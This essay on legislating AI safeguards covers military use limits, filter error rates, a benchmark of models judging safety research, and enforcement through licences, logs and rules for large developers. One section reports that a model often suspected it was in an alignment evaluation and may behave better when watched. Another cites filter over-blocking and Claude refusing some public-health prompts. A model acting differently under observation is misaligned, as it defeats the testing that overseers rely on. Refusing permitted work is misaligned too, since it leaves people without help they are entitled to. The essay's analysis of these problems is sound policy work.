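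The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) summarises a bill that would forbid the military from using AI in three ways, including to launch nuclear weapons and to conduct mass surveillance at home. Such a law doesn't need to mention safeguards, because it forbids these uses regardless of which model the military buys or what that model would refuse to do. Suppliers therefore can't compete by offering weaker limits.

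Autonomous weapons already come under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A former Pentagon official told Axios (*AI's mass surveillance problem*, 2026) that the department's policies are sufficient, but the department can rewrite them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated version of the directive within 90 days, and told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI quickly. That month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would write the existing directive into law, the Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. The amendment will bind the military only if it stays in the final defence bill.

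Secrecy weakens a statutory ban, because people under secret surveillance don't know they have a reason to sue. The ban would therefore need an inspector who has access to classified systems and whom the Secretary can't dismiss for an unwelcome report.

Anthropic's two restrictions also rest on different kinds of claim. One rests on the claim that Claude is too unreliable to choose targets. This is a claim about the product, like a manufacturer's warning that a ladder can't carry two people. The developer is well placed to make it, and independent testers can check it. Last year's defence act already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. At the appeal hearing, one of the judges who later ruled against Anthropic worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as Bloomberg Government's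 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. That worry is close to Anthropic's own reason for restricting Claude's use in weapons.

The objection to mass surveillance would remain even if Claude did it perfectly. It is mainly about how a government may treat its citizens, and a legislature has a much better right to decide that than a company. The law should therefore set limits on what the government may do, and the contract should require the government to follow the developer's tested limits on what the model can do. Until Congress acts, though, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit beyond existing law. That is a reason not to let the government punish a supplier for refusing, even if it may buy elsewhere.

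### Do AI safeguards judge better than people?

Lobel's argument for keeping people from interfering with a system assumes that the system performs better than they do. Whether an AI model's safeguards perform better than people depends on what the safeguards have to judge.

Filters mostly have to recognise familiar kinds of request, and they do this faster than any person could. But many of their blocks are mistakes, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those but blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. The filter classifies 99.5% of all requests correctly, yet a person who overrode every block would be right about 98% of the time.

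The break-even formula from the case for a ban implies that forbidding those overrides does more good than harm only if letting through a dangerous request is at least 53 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Letting through a request for help with a biological weapon easily passes that threshold, but a request for an insult doesn't. A law should therefore name specific harms and protect only the filters against them, rather than everything a company calls a safeguard.

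The operator may also know who is asking. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for public health work. A strict ban on weakening safeguards would have made this illegal.

AI does worse at judging disputed safety questions. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, in 92 pairs that experts had also judged. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

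With only 92 pairs, someone who tossed a coin for each would get between about 40% and 60% right in 95 of 100 attempts. So the best model's score of 60% is at the edge of what luck could produce, and a score slightly below half doesn't show that a model is worse than guessing. The gap between the best model and the human score of 77% is probably real, though the human figure is an estimate.

Judging research proposals is also very different from filtering. A model that does it badly may still recognise a request for a nerve agent. But some developers and regulators would like AI to do more than filter, such as deciding whether another system's plan is safe to carry out. *TASTE* is a reason not to make such decisions binding. It also shows that a model can get better at most things without getting better at judging proposals, so a regulator can't assume that next year's version will deserve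 more authority.

### Models that suspect a test

Somebody has to certify that a safeguard works before a law makes it binding. A car tester can assume that brakes will work the same way on the road as on the test track. A similar assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel engines because engineers had programmed them to detect when they were being tested. It may also fail for AI models, which might detect a test and behave differently even though nobody programmed them to.

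The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it an opportunity to deceive them.

If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, which the finding doesn't prove, certification becomes much weaker. Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is then below 0.1%, with 95% confidence, as long as the trials resemble real use. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only 120 trials show what it does when it suspects nothing, and those rule out only failure rates above 2.5%. The true number of such trials may be even smaller, since a model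 can suspect a test without writing that it does.

Real users give a model plenty of evidence that their work is real, so a regulator can't count on it to treat all use as a possible test, even though a model that did so might behave well everywhere. It helps to make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of actual use, but the next model may detect those too.

The problem is smaller for a simple filter that only sorts text into harmful and harmless, because testers can measure its errors on examples it hasn't seen and it has no plans to adapt. The problem is largest for safeguards that consist of the model's own trained behaviour. A legislator who wants to forbid people to switch off some safeguards could therefore start with the filters and treat the model's good behaviour as additional protection.

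For the rest, regulators have to keep checking after approval. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, says that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. If audits before release become less informative, regulators will have to rely more on monitoring and investigation, which both require access to systems that companies and armies prefer to keep private.

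### Where a ban would be hard to enforce

Downloadable models are the most obvious gap in the rule. Anyone with a model's weights and enough skill can remove its safety training without inspectors seeing it. A law could still forbid people to publish models altered in this way or to sell the service of altering them, as China forbids tools for removing labels from AI-generated content. Large websites that host models would probably comply, and most casual users wouldn't look elsewhere.

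A law against switching off AI safety systems could be useful without stopping everyone, just like the locks that Doctorow calls futile. But it would help little where one person can cause a catastrophe, which is the case legislators have most reason to worry about. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, and copies exist in countries with other laws.

For the most dangerous abilities, the duty has to apply before publication. The developer would have to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and keep the weights private if the result is bad enough. Developers can also leave some dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less for anyone to unlock. Both measures have drawbacks for researchers and small companies, which rely on downloadable models because they can study and change them.

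A second difficulty is that safety research often needs models without safeguards. Evaluators who want to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack have to switch off its refusals and filters, or they will measure only how well the safeguards work. Other researchers train models to misbehave to learn how to detect misbehaviour. An absolute ban would stop this work, much as the old American rule on reactor licences forbade the action that the crew at Three Mile Island needed to take.

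The third difficulty is that companies use their models internally. Staff can work with a new model before anyone else knows it exists, and they may use versions without the filters customers get. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A visiting outsider would need to know which of many versions was running, with which settings, and on whose orders. Until someone inside reports it, the company may be the only one that knows it has switched off a safeguard.

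### Licences, logs and the largest developers

Legislators can exempt research through licences. A public body could permit a named team to use a particular model without its safeguards, on isolated computers and until a fixed date. This body, not the developer, should decide, because a company has little reason to approve its harshest critics. Licensing can cause delays, and a university group that waits eight months for permission may end up studying a model that nobody uses any more. Licences should therefore cover classes of models and remain valid when a new version appears.

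Logs would help apply the rule to companies and armies. Claude Gov's monitor already records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic, which built it, can't see the scores. A law could require an inspector with a security clearance to read a sample of them, so that someone outside the chain of command could notice possible misuse without Anthropic seeing military secrets. Ordinary companies' logs wouldn't need to contain any conversations. A record of who changed which safeguard, when and why would be enough for a first inspection, as long as the person who changes the settings can't also edit the record.

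The most promising way to limit the work is to concentrate on a few large developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. They may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

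A company that promises a safeguard in its framework and then quietly switches it off would break this law. But the company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law protects a safeguard only while the framework promises it. A stricter law could list a few safeguards that a company may not remove without a regulator's consent, such as filters that block help with biological weapons and logs of the company's internal use of its models.

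Smaller companies would object less to such a law than to a general ban, and a regulator could inspect half a dozen firms much more easily than every business that uses a chatbot. But this advantage won't last, because developers keep learning to train strong models with less computing power, and a threshold based on computing power misses more of these models each year. Downloadable models also catch up with the largest companies' private ones. Duties on those companies can delay the point when anyone can run a very capable model without safeguards, which gives others time to prepare, for example by fixing software that such a model could attack.
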